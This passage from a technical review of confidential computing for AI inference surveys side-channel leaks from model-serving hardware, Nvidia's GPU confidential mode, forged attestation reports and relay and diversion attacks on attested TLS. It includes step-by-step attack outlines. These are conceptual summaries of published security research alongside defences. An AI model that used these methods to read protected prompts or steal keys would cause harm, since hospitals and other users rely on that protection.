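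On UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, a language model rated 56% to 87% of the reconstructed answers as equivalent in meaning to the originals, depending on the model and the computer. This rating was lenient, since it counted a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as equivalent to one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. By a stricter measure, up to 58% of the full answers were very close to the originals.

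The attack recovered the gist of the first 32 tokens in 30% of answers from a live installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, compared with 62% in the matching laboratory test. Disabling simultaneous multithreading blocks the attack but can reduce the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. Rearranging the table in memory only forces the attacker to measure it again, which took as little as six minutes.

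Two earlier attacks also targeted models on ordinary computers. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) monitored the embedding table, which maps each token to the list of numbers the model computes with. Gao, Hu and colleagues recovered both input and output text. Weiss and colleagues note that both attacks require the attacker to share the model's data in memory, which is not usually the case.

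None of these results transfers directly to a confidential VM, because the VM does not share its private pages with a spy. But a malicious host has other ways to time its measurements. Hornetz and colleagues expect detokenization to leak under TDX too, because each entry in llama.cpp's table has a distinctive position relative to the cache lines, but they did not test this.

### Leaks between GPUs

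Large models run on several GPUs at once, and the pattern of traffic between the GPUs depends on the work. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found that a program could observe other users' traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, through the GPU's performance counters and through delays on a busy link. Using both signals, a spy in the same VM could tell which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. This score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases that the spy finds.

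The signal also crossed from one VM to another. The researchers rented a Google machine with four GPUs and divided it into two VMs themselves. From one VM, they identified which of 50 cartoon characters the other was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. NVBleed recognises a pattern from a known list. Kaiser's slides describe it as reading across VMs "at 88% rate", which wrongly suggests that it copies data.

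The experiments used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are older than Nvidia's confidential mode. Nvidia disables the performance counters on an H100 in full confidential mode, which removes one of the attack's two signals. Within one VM, delays alone still identified characters with a score above 83%. Sampling the counters only once a second still gave a score above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

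In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues attacked a newer arrangement in which up to seven tenants share one H100. Nvidia gives each tenant a separate part of the GPU's cache, so Prime+Probe does not work between them. But some operations require the GPU to finish earlier memory accesses first, and Gu and colleagues found that this slows certain reads in every part of the cache.

Starting a new piece of work on the GPU causes such a delay. Language models start new work constantly, in a pattern that differs from model to model, so another tenant could identify the model and estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. Nvidia plans to offer this partitioning in confidential mode too, but the team could not test the combination because Nvidia had not yet released the driver.

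### Prompt caches shared between users

A TEE that works as designed can still leak information if the approved program inside it shares results between users. Many inference servers save the intermediate results for a prompt. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and starts its answer sooner.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises earlier work by Zheng and colleagues that exploited this saving in an attack. An ordinary customer sends guesses to the service and times the replies. A fast reply means somebody else's recent prompt began with the same words. Some servers also reuse answers to prompts with a similar meaning, so a guess need not match word for word.

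The attacker needs only an account on the service and a connection to the same inference server as the victim. Isolation and attestation do not prevent the leak, because the shared cache is part of the program that the TEE protects. The provider can remove the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but the server then has to repeat work for text that many customers send. The provider can still share cached results for its own fixed instructions, which contain nothing private. To find out whether a service separates its caches, a customer has to check the source code behind the measurement.

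### The size and timing of streamed answers

Most services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. The TEE encrypts each piece before it leaves, but the usual encryption adds a constant number of bytes, so a longer piece still produces a longer packet. Anyone on the route, including the host, an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can see the sizes and times of the packets. Researchers have used packet sizes to infer the length of each token and reconstruct the text of answers.

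McDonald and Bar Or tried instead to recognise the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each repeated 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering questions using only the encrypted traffic.

When the results are projected to a realistic network, where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations for 17 of the 28 models, with no false alarms. Such a classifier would suit a government that wants to find a few people who discuss a forbidden subject and does not need to find them all.

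But the projection is fragile. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as test cases, one false alarm among them would be a rate of 0.85 per 10,000. An observer who finds 20% of the relevant conversations would correctly identify 0.2 for every 10,000 unrelated ones, so only about 19% of the alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also point out that an attacker with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, could do better.

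The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked unusually badly. The scores below summarise the trade-off between false alarms and missed conversations, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

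Sending several tokens at a time helped much more with most other models. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. By November 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had begun adding random text, and McDonald and Bar Or judged that this probably made the known attack impractical. A complete defence would send packets of equal size at equal intervals, or wait until the answer is finished and pad it to a standard length. These methods would use more bandwidth or delay the reply.

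### One tenant per server

To avoid sharing hardware between tenants, Kaiser recommends in the talk that each tenant have its own server and its own copy of Kubernetes, the software that assigns containers to servers. In support, Kaiser counts 39 attacks since 2023 on resources that tenants share, and none on security chips that keep secrets on separate silicon.

The count is weak evidence about TEEs because it includes escapes from ordinary containers, an attack that times a computer's solid-state drive from a browser tab, and a flaw in RISC-V processors. The subtotals on a later slide add up to 37. But the argument does not depend on the count and can be tested against the attacks themselves.

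| Leak | Attacker | Shown inside a TEE | Stopped by one tenant per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay, TDXploit, TDX performance counters | Malicious host | Yes | No |
| Detokenization | Program on the same computer | No | Only if it belongs to another tenant |
| NVBleed between VMs, Behind Bars | Another tenant | No | Yes |
| Shared prompt cache | Another user of the service | No, but a TEE does not prevent it | No |
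| Whisper Leak | Network observer | No, but a TEE does not prevent it | No |

A dedicated server completely removes attacks by other tenants, which no software defence is certain to do. But if the provider still runs the hypervisor, it can trace the tokenizer as easily as on a shared server. Kaiser overlooks this in saying that only physical access remains a risk, and that it is the provider's responsibility. To prevent this tracing, the tenant would have to run the host software too, and would still depend on the provider for firmware and physical security.

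A single tenant can also have many users. The start-up that serves the hospital is one tenant, but all its customers send their prompts to the same inference program, so they can still probe a shared prompt cache.

Giving one tenant exclusive use of a server adds little cost if the tenant's model is large enough to fill every GPU, because no other tenant would fit anyway. If the model needs only a seventh of one GPU, exclusive use leaves most of an expensive machine idle.

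## Extending protection to GPUs

A confidential VM protects data in the server's main memory, but a large language model runs mostly on a GPU, which has its own processors and memory. While the service runs, GPU memory holds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers computed from each prompt. TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect this memory or PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its GPU. With an ordinary GPU, the host could therefore read the hospital's records and copy the start-up's weights without attacking the VM.

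The VM cannot prevent this just by encrypting what it sends, because the GPU must compute on plaintext. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts its link to the VM. The mode requires a VM protected by TDX or SEV, because the GPU's driver runs in the VM and holds the encryption keys. An attacker who breaks into the VM therefore gains access to the GPU as well.

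Nvidia publishes little more than an outline of the design. Much of the detail comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced the calls that Nvidia's open-source driver made to an H100 and compared them with the company's patents. They extended the study in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026.

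### Starting in confidential mode

A memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting that turns confidential mode on, and a change takes effect only when the GPU resets. The host can change this setting, so the customer has to confirm it through attestation.

An H100 starts up using several small built-in processors. The Foundation Security Processor first checks its firmware using code fixed in the chip. The driver then supplies the software for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources and communicates with the driver. The host could replace this software as it passes through unprotected memory, so the Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on a small loader, and the loader checks the main program before starting it. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory. Gu and colleagues could not establish exactly how SEC2 starts, because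 that step happens inside the GPU.

The driver and the System Processor next use SPDM, an industry standard for secure sessions with devices, to agree on a shared secret. They do this through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same secret from messages that do not reveal it to an observer. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from the secret. Six protect traffic with the System Processor, and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy engine has one pair of keys for the kernel and another for ordinary programs, and each pair has one key per direction.

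### Closing the GPU's memory

A host normally controls a GPU through regions of its own address space that map to the GPU's control registers and memory. Confidential mode blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register region of an H100, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 locations). Nvidia has not fully documented what these locations do, so the researchers could not judge whether they are harmless.

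The GPU also sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host cannot reach. A program that uses this region cannot write outside it, and any attempt causes a fault. Only units that encrypt data as it leaves, chiefly the copy engines, can move data out of the region. Nvidia adapted this rule from an older feature that kept decoded films from leaving GPU memory except through the display output.

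The H100 relies solely on access control to secure its protected memory region, according to Gu and colleagues, and does not encrypt it. The memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, where Nvidia considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers. An attacker could open the package and probe the connections, but Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues consider them very likely to destroy the chip.

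Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU package. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with those chips. The notes do not mention memory encryption for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU.

Unencrypted memory inside the GPU package is probably safer from the operator's technicians than the encrypted DDR5 modules beside the CPU, because the package has no socket for an interposer like the one in TEE.fail. But the VM still uses the server's DDR5. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection from interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory among Nvidia's goals. Nvidia can secure PCIe by itself, but protecting DDR memory depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. The combined system therefore falls short of Nvidia's goal.

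### Encrypted staging buffers

Devices can't access a confidential VM's private memory, and the VM can't access the GPU's protected region, so the VM and GPU exchange data through a staging buffer in memory that the host can read. To load the start-up's weights, the driver encrypts them with a session key and copies the ciphertext into the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches the ciphertext, checks its integrity and decrypts it into the protected region. The model's answers return the same way.

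The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It encrypts the *i*-th 16-byte block of a message as

C = P ⊕ E(IV, *i*)

where P is the plaintext block and E encrypts two numbers with the session key. IV, the initialisation vector, changes with every message. Suppose that a four-bit block 0110 occurs at the start of two messages, and that E gives 1010 for the first and 0111 for the second. The ciphertexts are 1100 and 0001, so an observer cannot tell that the plaintexts match. This defeats the kind of dictionary that TEE.fail compiled from memory traffic.

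Each message also carries a tag that the receiver recomputes with its own copy of the key to detect any alteration. Both ends count messages, and the receiver uses its own count to decrypt. Resending an old message fails because the receiver's count has already advanced.

An initialization vector (IV) must never repeat under the same key, so the driver has to replace the keys before it runs out of IVs. According to Nvidia, the August 2025 software could not do this in the multi-GPU mode of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. If the IVs ran out, the application crashed, and the VM had to be restarted to get new keys.

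### The GPU's own attestation report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates.

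The GPU's attestation report can hold 64 measurements of firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads the expected values for the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, and compares them with the report. Nvidia chose to measure registers that matter most for security, because the expected values for everything in the GPU would be too numerous and too hard to generate. The report does not identify the inference program or the model, so the VM's attestation has to cover those.

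After the GPU passes attestation, the user or the verification software sets a "ready" flag. The driver accepts no work until this flag is set. Nvidia also offers a developer mode, which keeps the encryption but re-enables the GPU's performance counters. In the August 2025 software, the flag was already set in this mode. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, but a customer who skips attestation could run a workload on it without noticing that it is in this mode.

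### What the host could still see

Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the VM and the GPU, assuming an attacker who controls the host software. They tested single H100s in SEV-SNP guests with two versions of Nvidia's driver.

| Route | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the System Processor | Read headers, and change queue positions so that commands might repeat, move or disappear |
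| Memory transfers through the System Processor | Distinguish 4,096-byte transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Memory fault reports | See when a new fault occurs |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Read and alter some queue positions and completion signals |
| Wiping of freed memory | Read the commands and alter the completion signals |
| CUDA programs, including user data and weights | Unknown |

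The command headers leaked because the driver encrypted only the contents of each command. An unencrypted table listed the addresses of the queues, and its first entry was its own address, which made the table easy to find in memory. Some headers revealed the type of command with high accuracy. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

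SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its completion signals return unprotected. A malicious host could therefore interfere with the signal that tells the driver the GPU has wiped some memory. The host could also direct SEC2 to a different list of commands, though SEC2 would reject any without a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed this redirection as denial of service, which is outside the threat model, but in the later paper they call it a partial loss of integrity.

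None of these experiments exposed any prompts or model weights. But the researchers could not inspect the most important route, because the parts of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs) that handle user data are closed source. They saw these parts request encryption keys and call a cryptographic library, which is consistent with Nvidia's description, but they could not confirm that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

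Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team, but neither version of the study includes a reply from the company. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions, and making transfer times constant or randomly varied. They also found that newer drivers have a separate key for encrypting the wiping commands, but the software does not yet use it.

### The borrowed GPU report

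A driver in a genuine confidential VM fetches the GPU's report through its encrypted session with the GPU, so the host cannot substitute a report from another GPU. A remote customer lacks this assurance because the VM forwards the report. The customer receives proof that a certain VM is running on a protected CPU and separate proof that a genuine Nvidia GPU is in confidential mode, but the GPU's report does not identify the VM using it.

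Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap in TEE.fail. They used their stolen Intel key to forge a CPU report for an unprotected machine, then presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer's GPU. They tested the method on a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built with dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in TDX. The two applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

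The researchers say that they did not attack Nvidia's hardware. They borrowed an authentic GPU report and used Intel's key to forge the CPU report, so replacing the GPU or its firmware would not have stopped the forgery. Press accounts often blurred this distinction. Daily Security Review's headline, *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*, does not distinguish between the three companies. CyberInsider reports that the team bypassed Nvidia's protections to impersonate attested GPUs, which is correct but could suggest a flaw in the GPU itself.

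One response is to check the two reports together. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's verification service examines the GPU's report along with the CPU's measurements. This protects customers who would otherwise check only one, but two valid reports can still come from different machines. A VM could also include a hash of the GPU's report in its own report. That would link the two as long as the CPU's signature is trustworthy, but an attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign any hash.

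Even if the GPU's signed report identified its VM, a forged CPU report could still expose the customer's data. The attacker could buy a real GPU, put it in confidential mode and run the driver on an unprotected machine. The driver has the session keys and handles the prompts before encrypting them, so the attacker could read everything. A remedy must therefore make the CPU's report reliable too. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) propose proving which provider's machine hosts the VM. Their design relies on the provider to protect the hardware physically and issue correct certificates, but not to keep the VM's data confidential.

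### Admitting the GPU into the VM

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that lets a confidential VM accept a device as part of its protected environment. The GPU can then read and write the VM's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

When the host assigns a GPU to the VM, a trusted component on the CPU side opens an SPDM session with a counterpart inside the GPU. The CPU-side component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which accepts or rejects the device. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link then encrypts the traffic. The IOMMU, the unit that checks devices' memory accesses, lets the GPU reach only the memory of the VM that accepted it.

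TDISP partly links the two proofs, because the CPU's trusted component authenticates the GPU at the other end of its encrypted link. The VM's attestation can then cover that particular GPU. A remote customer still has to trust the CPU's report, so a stolen Intel key remains a threat. Direct access also increases the harm a compromised GPU can do. With staging buffers, the GPU receives only what the VM sends it, but under TDISP it can access private memory, so its firmware joins the VM's trusted computing base.

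The new method requires support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added initial support for the encrypted link and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and more support is due to follow.

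### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Large models often need more than one GPU. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, while each H100 in Gu and colleagues' server had 80 GB of memory. The GPUs exchange activations over NVLink, so a multi-GPU service has to protect the NVLink connections too.

Hopper first supported only one GPU per confidential VM. Nvidia then added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. To improve performance, this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic. Attestation includes the switches. Software on the host should still be unable to reach the data, but someone who can tap the links or switches might read or alter it.

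Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, but Nvidia described this feature before customers could use it. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper includes an encrypted mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes allow only one per VM. A user later reported in a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on driver 590. Nvidia now lists the mode for the B200 and B300 and has published speed tests of a B300 server. The tests show that the feature runs, but they do not test its security. Gu and colleagues' security experiments covered only the H100.

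| Product and mode | GPUs per VM | Traffic between GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None | Released |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Released |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Released after the August 2025 software |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 in August 2025 | None | Released |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack of 72 | Encrypted, according to the announcement | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

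In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every bus. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives the planned release date. Both articles describe the announcement, not tests of the system. VentureBeat praises the design but says the benefit depends on the attestation claims holding up in production.

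The rack could make the two proofs easier to link because one company designs both the CPU and the GPU. The customer would also depend on that company for nearly all the hardware. Whether the CPU's memory would withstand an attack like TEE.fail depends on whether its encryption is deterministic, and the phrase "every bus encrypted" does not specify that.

Models that span several servers also need a connection between those servers, but in the August 2025 software, confidential mode did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Nvidia also lists many programming functions that the mode disables, including some for sharing memory between the CPU and GPU. These restrictions qualify the promise in Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* that customers can move any model into a protected environment without changing code.

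### Other accelerators

Academic researchers designed protected GPUs before Nvidia did, but they could not change commercial chips. Graviton (2018) required a new command processor, so it could be evaluated only by emulation. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU instead, but left PCIe and GPU memory open to physical attacks. Other teams have worked on AI accelerators such as IPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, designers generally have more freedom to customise this hardware.

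AMD's SEV-TIO provides the CPU's side of the connection to a trusted device, so it protects a model only if the accelerator can also block outside access to its memory and attest its firmware. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's rack with AMD's Helios, which it says prioritizes open standards for connecting GPUs, but does not describe a confidential mode for AMD's GPUs. A start-up that wants to run its model on those GPUs therefore needs evidence that they can isolate their memory and attest their firmware, as well as an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

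Apple silicon avoids the vulnerable link between CPU and GPU because both are on one chip and share its memory. Google's TPUs are separate accelerators, so they need protected links and memory just as Nvidia's GPUs do. When Apple or Google runs a service on its own chips, the customer has no independent chip maker to vouch for the operator's machines.

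## Tying an attestation to a connection, a machine and an operator

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine machine somewhere runs the expected software. A hospital that sends patient records over the internet also needs to know whether that machine is at the other end of its connection and who has physical control of it. The borrowed GPU report worked because two valid proofs came from different computers. Similarly, a valid report can come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection.

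### How a client recognises a server

Most internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity. In TLS 1.3, the current version, they agree on keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The client chooses a secret number *x* and sends *g*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *p*, called its key share, where *g* and *p* are fixed public numbers. The server chooses *y* and sends *g*<sup>*y*</sup> mod *p*. Each side raises the other's share to the power of its own secret, mod *p*, and both get the same result.

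Suppose *g* = 5 and *p* = 23. A client with *x* = 6 sends 8, and a server with *y* = 15 sends 19. The client computes 19<sup>6</sup> mod 23, the server computes 8<sup>15</sup> mod 23, and both get 2. An observer sees only the 8 and the 19. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to compute the secrets from the shares.

The client cannot tell from the key exchange alone whose share it received. The server sends a certificate that ties its public key to its hostname, issued by a certification authority that the client trusts. It then signs the handshake messages with the matching secret key. Both sides confirm that their records of the messages match, and the client starts sending data. The keys that encrypt this data depend on the shared secret and on every handshake message up to the server's last one.

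None of this shows what software the server runs. A gateway that holds the start-up's certificate and secret key could accept the hospital's connection, read the records and pass them on to a confidential VM.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the connection. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by when the hardware signs the report.

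A server can get its attestation report before the TLS handshake and put it in its certificate, as Intel's RA-TLS does for SGX enclaves. The TLS protocol stays the same, but the report may be old, and Usama and Peg (2026) show how an attacker can replay one in a new connection. If the hardware signs the report during the handshake, the client can supply a nonce and get a fresh report, but developers have to make invasive changes to TLS. The two sides can also complete an ordinary handshake first and then exchange the report over the encrypted connection.

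| When the hardware signs | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certification authority and application | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS protocol and application | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | Application | None |

### Diversion to another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF proposal that adds freshness to the attestation report. In both, the server sends its report in place of the usual certificate. It signs the handshake with a short-term key that it generates, and the report covers this key. The client learns what the server runs but no longer checks the server's name.

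Suppose the start-up's server is in a guarded data centre in Frankfurt. A thief controls a router on the hospital's route and owns a TDX server, which runs the start-up's published software in a confidential VM. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The hospital's client opens a connection to the start-up, and the thief redirects it to the other server.
2. The confidential VM on the thief's server generates an ephemeral key and gets a report that covers the key and the client's nonce.
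3. The client finds a genuine chip, current firmware, the expected measurement and a fresh nonce, so it accepts the connection.
4. The hospital sends its records to the thief's server.

If the start-up's key broker accepts any genuine machine, the VM can obtain the model's weights too and answer normally.

The thief still cannot read the records if the TEE works, because the approved software keeps them in protected memory. But the thief owns the machine and can install an interposer. Sardar and colleagues say that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of every attested TLS connection. A thief with a stolen attestation key could forge the report without a TEE.

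How much diversion matters by itself is debatable. Sakurai treats every TEE with an acceptable report as equally trustworthy, so diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. That is reasonable if confidentiality is the only concern, but a hospital that must keep its records in one country would object to diversion even to an intact TEE abroad.

Asking for an ordinary certificate as well as the report removes most of this weakness, because the thief would then also need the secret key for the start-up's certificate, or a certification authority willing to issue a false certificate. The extra check helps less against an operator that already manages its customer's certificate.

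### Relaying a genuine report

In a relay attack, the thief sits between the hospital and the genuine server and passes off the server's report as their own. How hard this is depends on what the report covers.

If an attestation report covers only the nonce sent by the client, such as a hospital, a thief who intercepts the connection can forward the nonce to the genuine server, receive a fresh report and send it back to the hospital. The report passes the hospital's check, even though the hospital has agreed its encryption keys with the thief. The thief reads the hospital's records and passes them on to the real service, so the hospital gets the correct answer and doesn't notice the theft. The thief needs no secret and no TEE unless the hospital also checks a certificate.

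Most of the affected systems therefore also include the server's ephemeral public key in the report, so the thief has to sign the handshake with the matching secret key. CVE-2026-33697 concerns a thief who has obtained that key. The thief chooses a new Diffie–Hellman share, signs the handshake with the stolen key and attaches a genuine report, which matches the key but contains nothing that identifies the connection.

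NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access, side channels and attacks on speculative execution as ways to extract the key. A bug in the server's software could also leak it. The key may be easy to guess if the VM generated it from poor random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw in some Zen 5 processors that could make the random number instruction return insufficiently random values while still signaling success. They do not show that this flaw exposed any particular system.

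Stealing a key from a VM can expose more prompts than stealing the prompts directly. A key is short, and it unlocks every later connection until the server replaces it. The attack on TDX through performance counters was fast enough to read a key but too slow to keep up with the prompts on a busy server. With the key, a thief can receive those prompts on another computer.

### Seven ways of binding a report

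Channel binding cryptographically ties an attestation report to one particular connection. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports an analysis, done with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, of seven ways to create this tie during the handshake. The analysis used ProVerif, which treats the cryptography as perfect and searches for sequences of messages that let an attacker break a stated goal.

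The goal was that whenever a client accepts a report that a server issued, the client's connection has the same key as the connection in which the server issued it. The researchers tested this for three keys in turn: the Diffie–Hellman shared secret, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the user's data. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides derive from the client's opening message.

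| What the report covers | Tied to shared secret | Tied to handshake key | Tied to data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| Client's attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | No | No | No |
| All three of the above values | Yes | No | No |
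| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most because the data key encrypts the hospital's records in transit. Even the researchers' own proposal fails there because the server sends the report in its certificate message, while the data key also depends on later messages, up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. Sardar concludes that attestation during the handshake may never reach this level without additional assumptions.

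The finding that none of the seven prevented relay assumes a strong attacker who can control the network and learn the server's ephemeral secret key. The researchers started from a version in which they had already fixed diversion, so the relay attack is a separate problem. They modelled only the server's authentication and left out handshakes that start from a key the two sides already share.

### Affected systems and the severity dispute

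The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the first public advisory followed in March 2026. Cocos AI includes its own product among the vulnerable ones in *TLS and TEEs*, its account of the findings.

| System | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI | Advisory in March for versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, with no patch at the time, and two more in August |
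| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisories in July and August, but still vulnerable according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Privasys, versions of two TLS libraries | Advisories in September, then a move to attestation after the handshake |
| Proof of concept adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |

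The flaw also affects several proposed standards, and the authors of the oldest withdrew it in July 2026.

Sardar compares the vulnerability's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unreliable. It gives TEE.fail no score because Intel treats that attack as out of scope. It lists the two BreakFAST flaws at 5.9 and 4.2, but AMD's bulletin gives the more serious one 8.5. The relay attacker may also need to use one of these other attacks first to get the key.

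The attackers in this section start from quite different positions. All of them must be able to redirect or intercept the client's traffic.

| Attack | What else the attacker must hold |
|---|---|
| Diversion, to read the data | A compromised TEE that runs the same software, or a stolen attestation key |
| Relay, report covers only a nonce | Access to the genuine service |
| Relay, report covers the server's public key | The matching secret key from inside the TEE |

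### Is the hardware to blame?

The researchers who found the attested TLS flaw broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself, so vendors can repair the flaw in software. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, makes the same distinction. It accepts the research but rejects headlines suggesting that confidential computing's core trust mechanism was broken and might have no fix. The distinction is less reassuring for a hospital whose client has accepted the wrong server, because the hospital relies on the protocol as much as on the chip.

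Sakurai goes further and argues that if the report covers the server's key, a relay attack requires a physical attack, because the key cannot otherwise leave the TEE. Sakurai sets aside bugs in the server's software and assumes that attestation will reveal known firmware flaws. Sakurai also gives too little weight to side channels, which researchers have used to recover keys from TDX guests without physical access.

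### Attesting first and issuing credentials afterwards

Another option is to keep attestation out of the client's connection. The confidential VM attests once to an issuer, which gives it an ordinary certificate or another credential. The hospital's client then uses standard TLS. One IETF draft lets a server include an attestation report when it requests a certificate. SPIRE, an open-source system that issues identities to programs, can do something similar for SEV-SNP guests. The programs that later accept these identities never receive a report.

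This is the easiest design to adopt, because clients need no new software. But the hospital has to trust the issuer to have checked the report properly, and anyone who copies the credential's secret key can impersonate the service from a computer with no TEE until the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Gu who led the study of Nvidia's GPUs) classifies such credentials as long-lived.

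A key broker that releases model weights is less exposed to relay attacks, because it encrypts the key to the weights for the VM that attested. An attacker can't decrypt that key without the VM's secret key.

### Attesting after the handshake

In post-handshake designs, the client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection with the usual certificate. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) then uses RFC 9261, an existing standard that lets either side prove something more about itself over an open connection. In the exchange that Usama and Tiru (2026) outline, the client sends a request, and the server replies with a certificate message that contains its attestation report, a signature and a final check value. The server computes this value with a key that both sides derive from the secrets of that connection.

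By this time the handshake is over, so the report can cover a value derived from the whole handshake. A thief in the middle has two connections, one to the hospital and one to the genuine server, with different secrets. A report that the server issues for its connection to the thief will not match the hospital's connection. The client can also request a new report later in a long connection.

However, the application must now wait until the verifier has accepted the report before sending the patient records. The encrypted connection already works before the report arrives, so a badly written program could send them too early.

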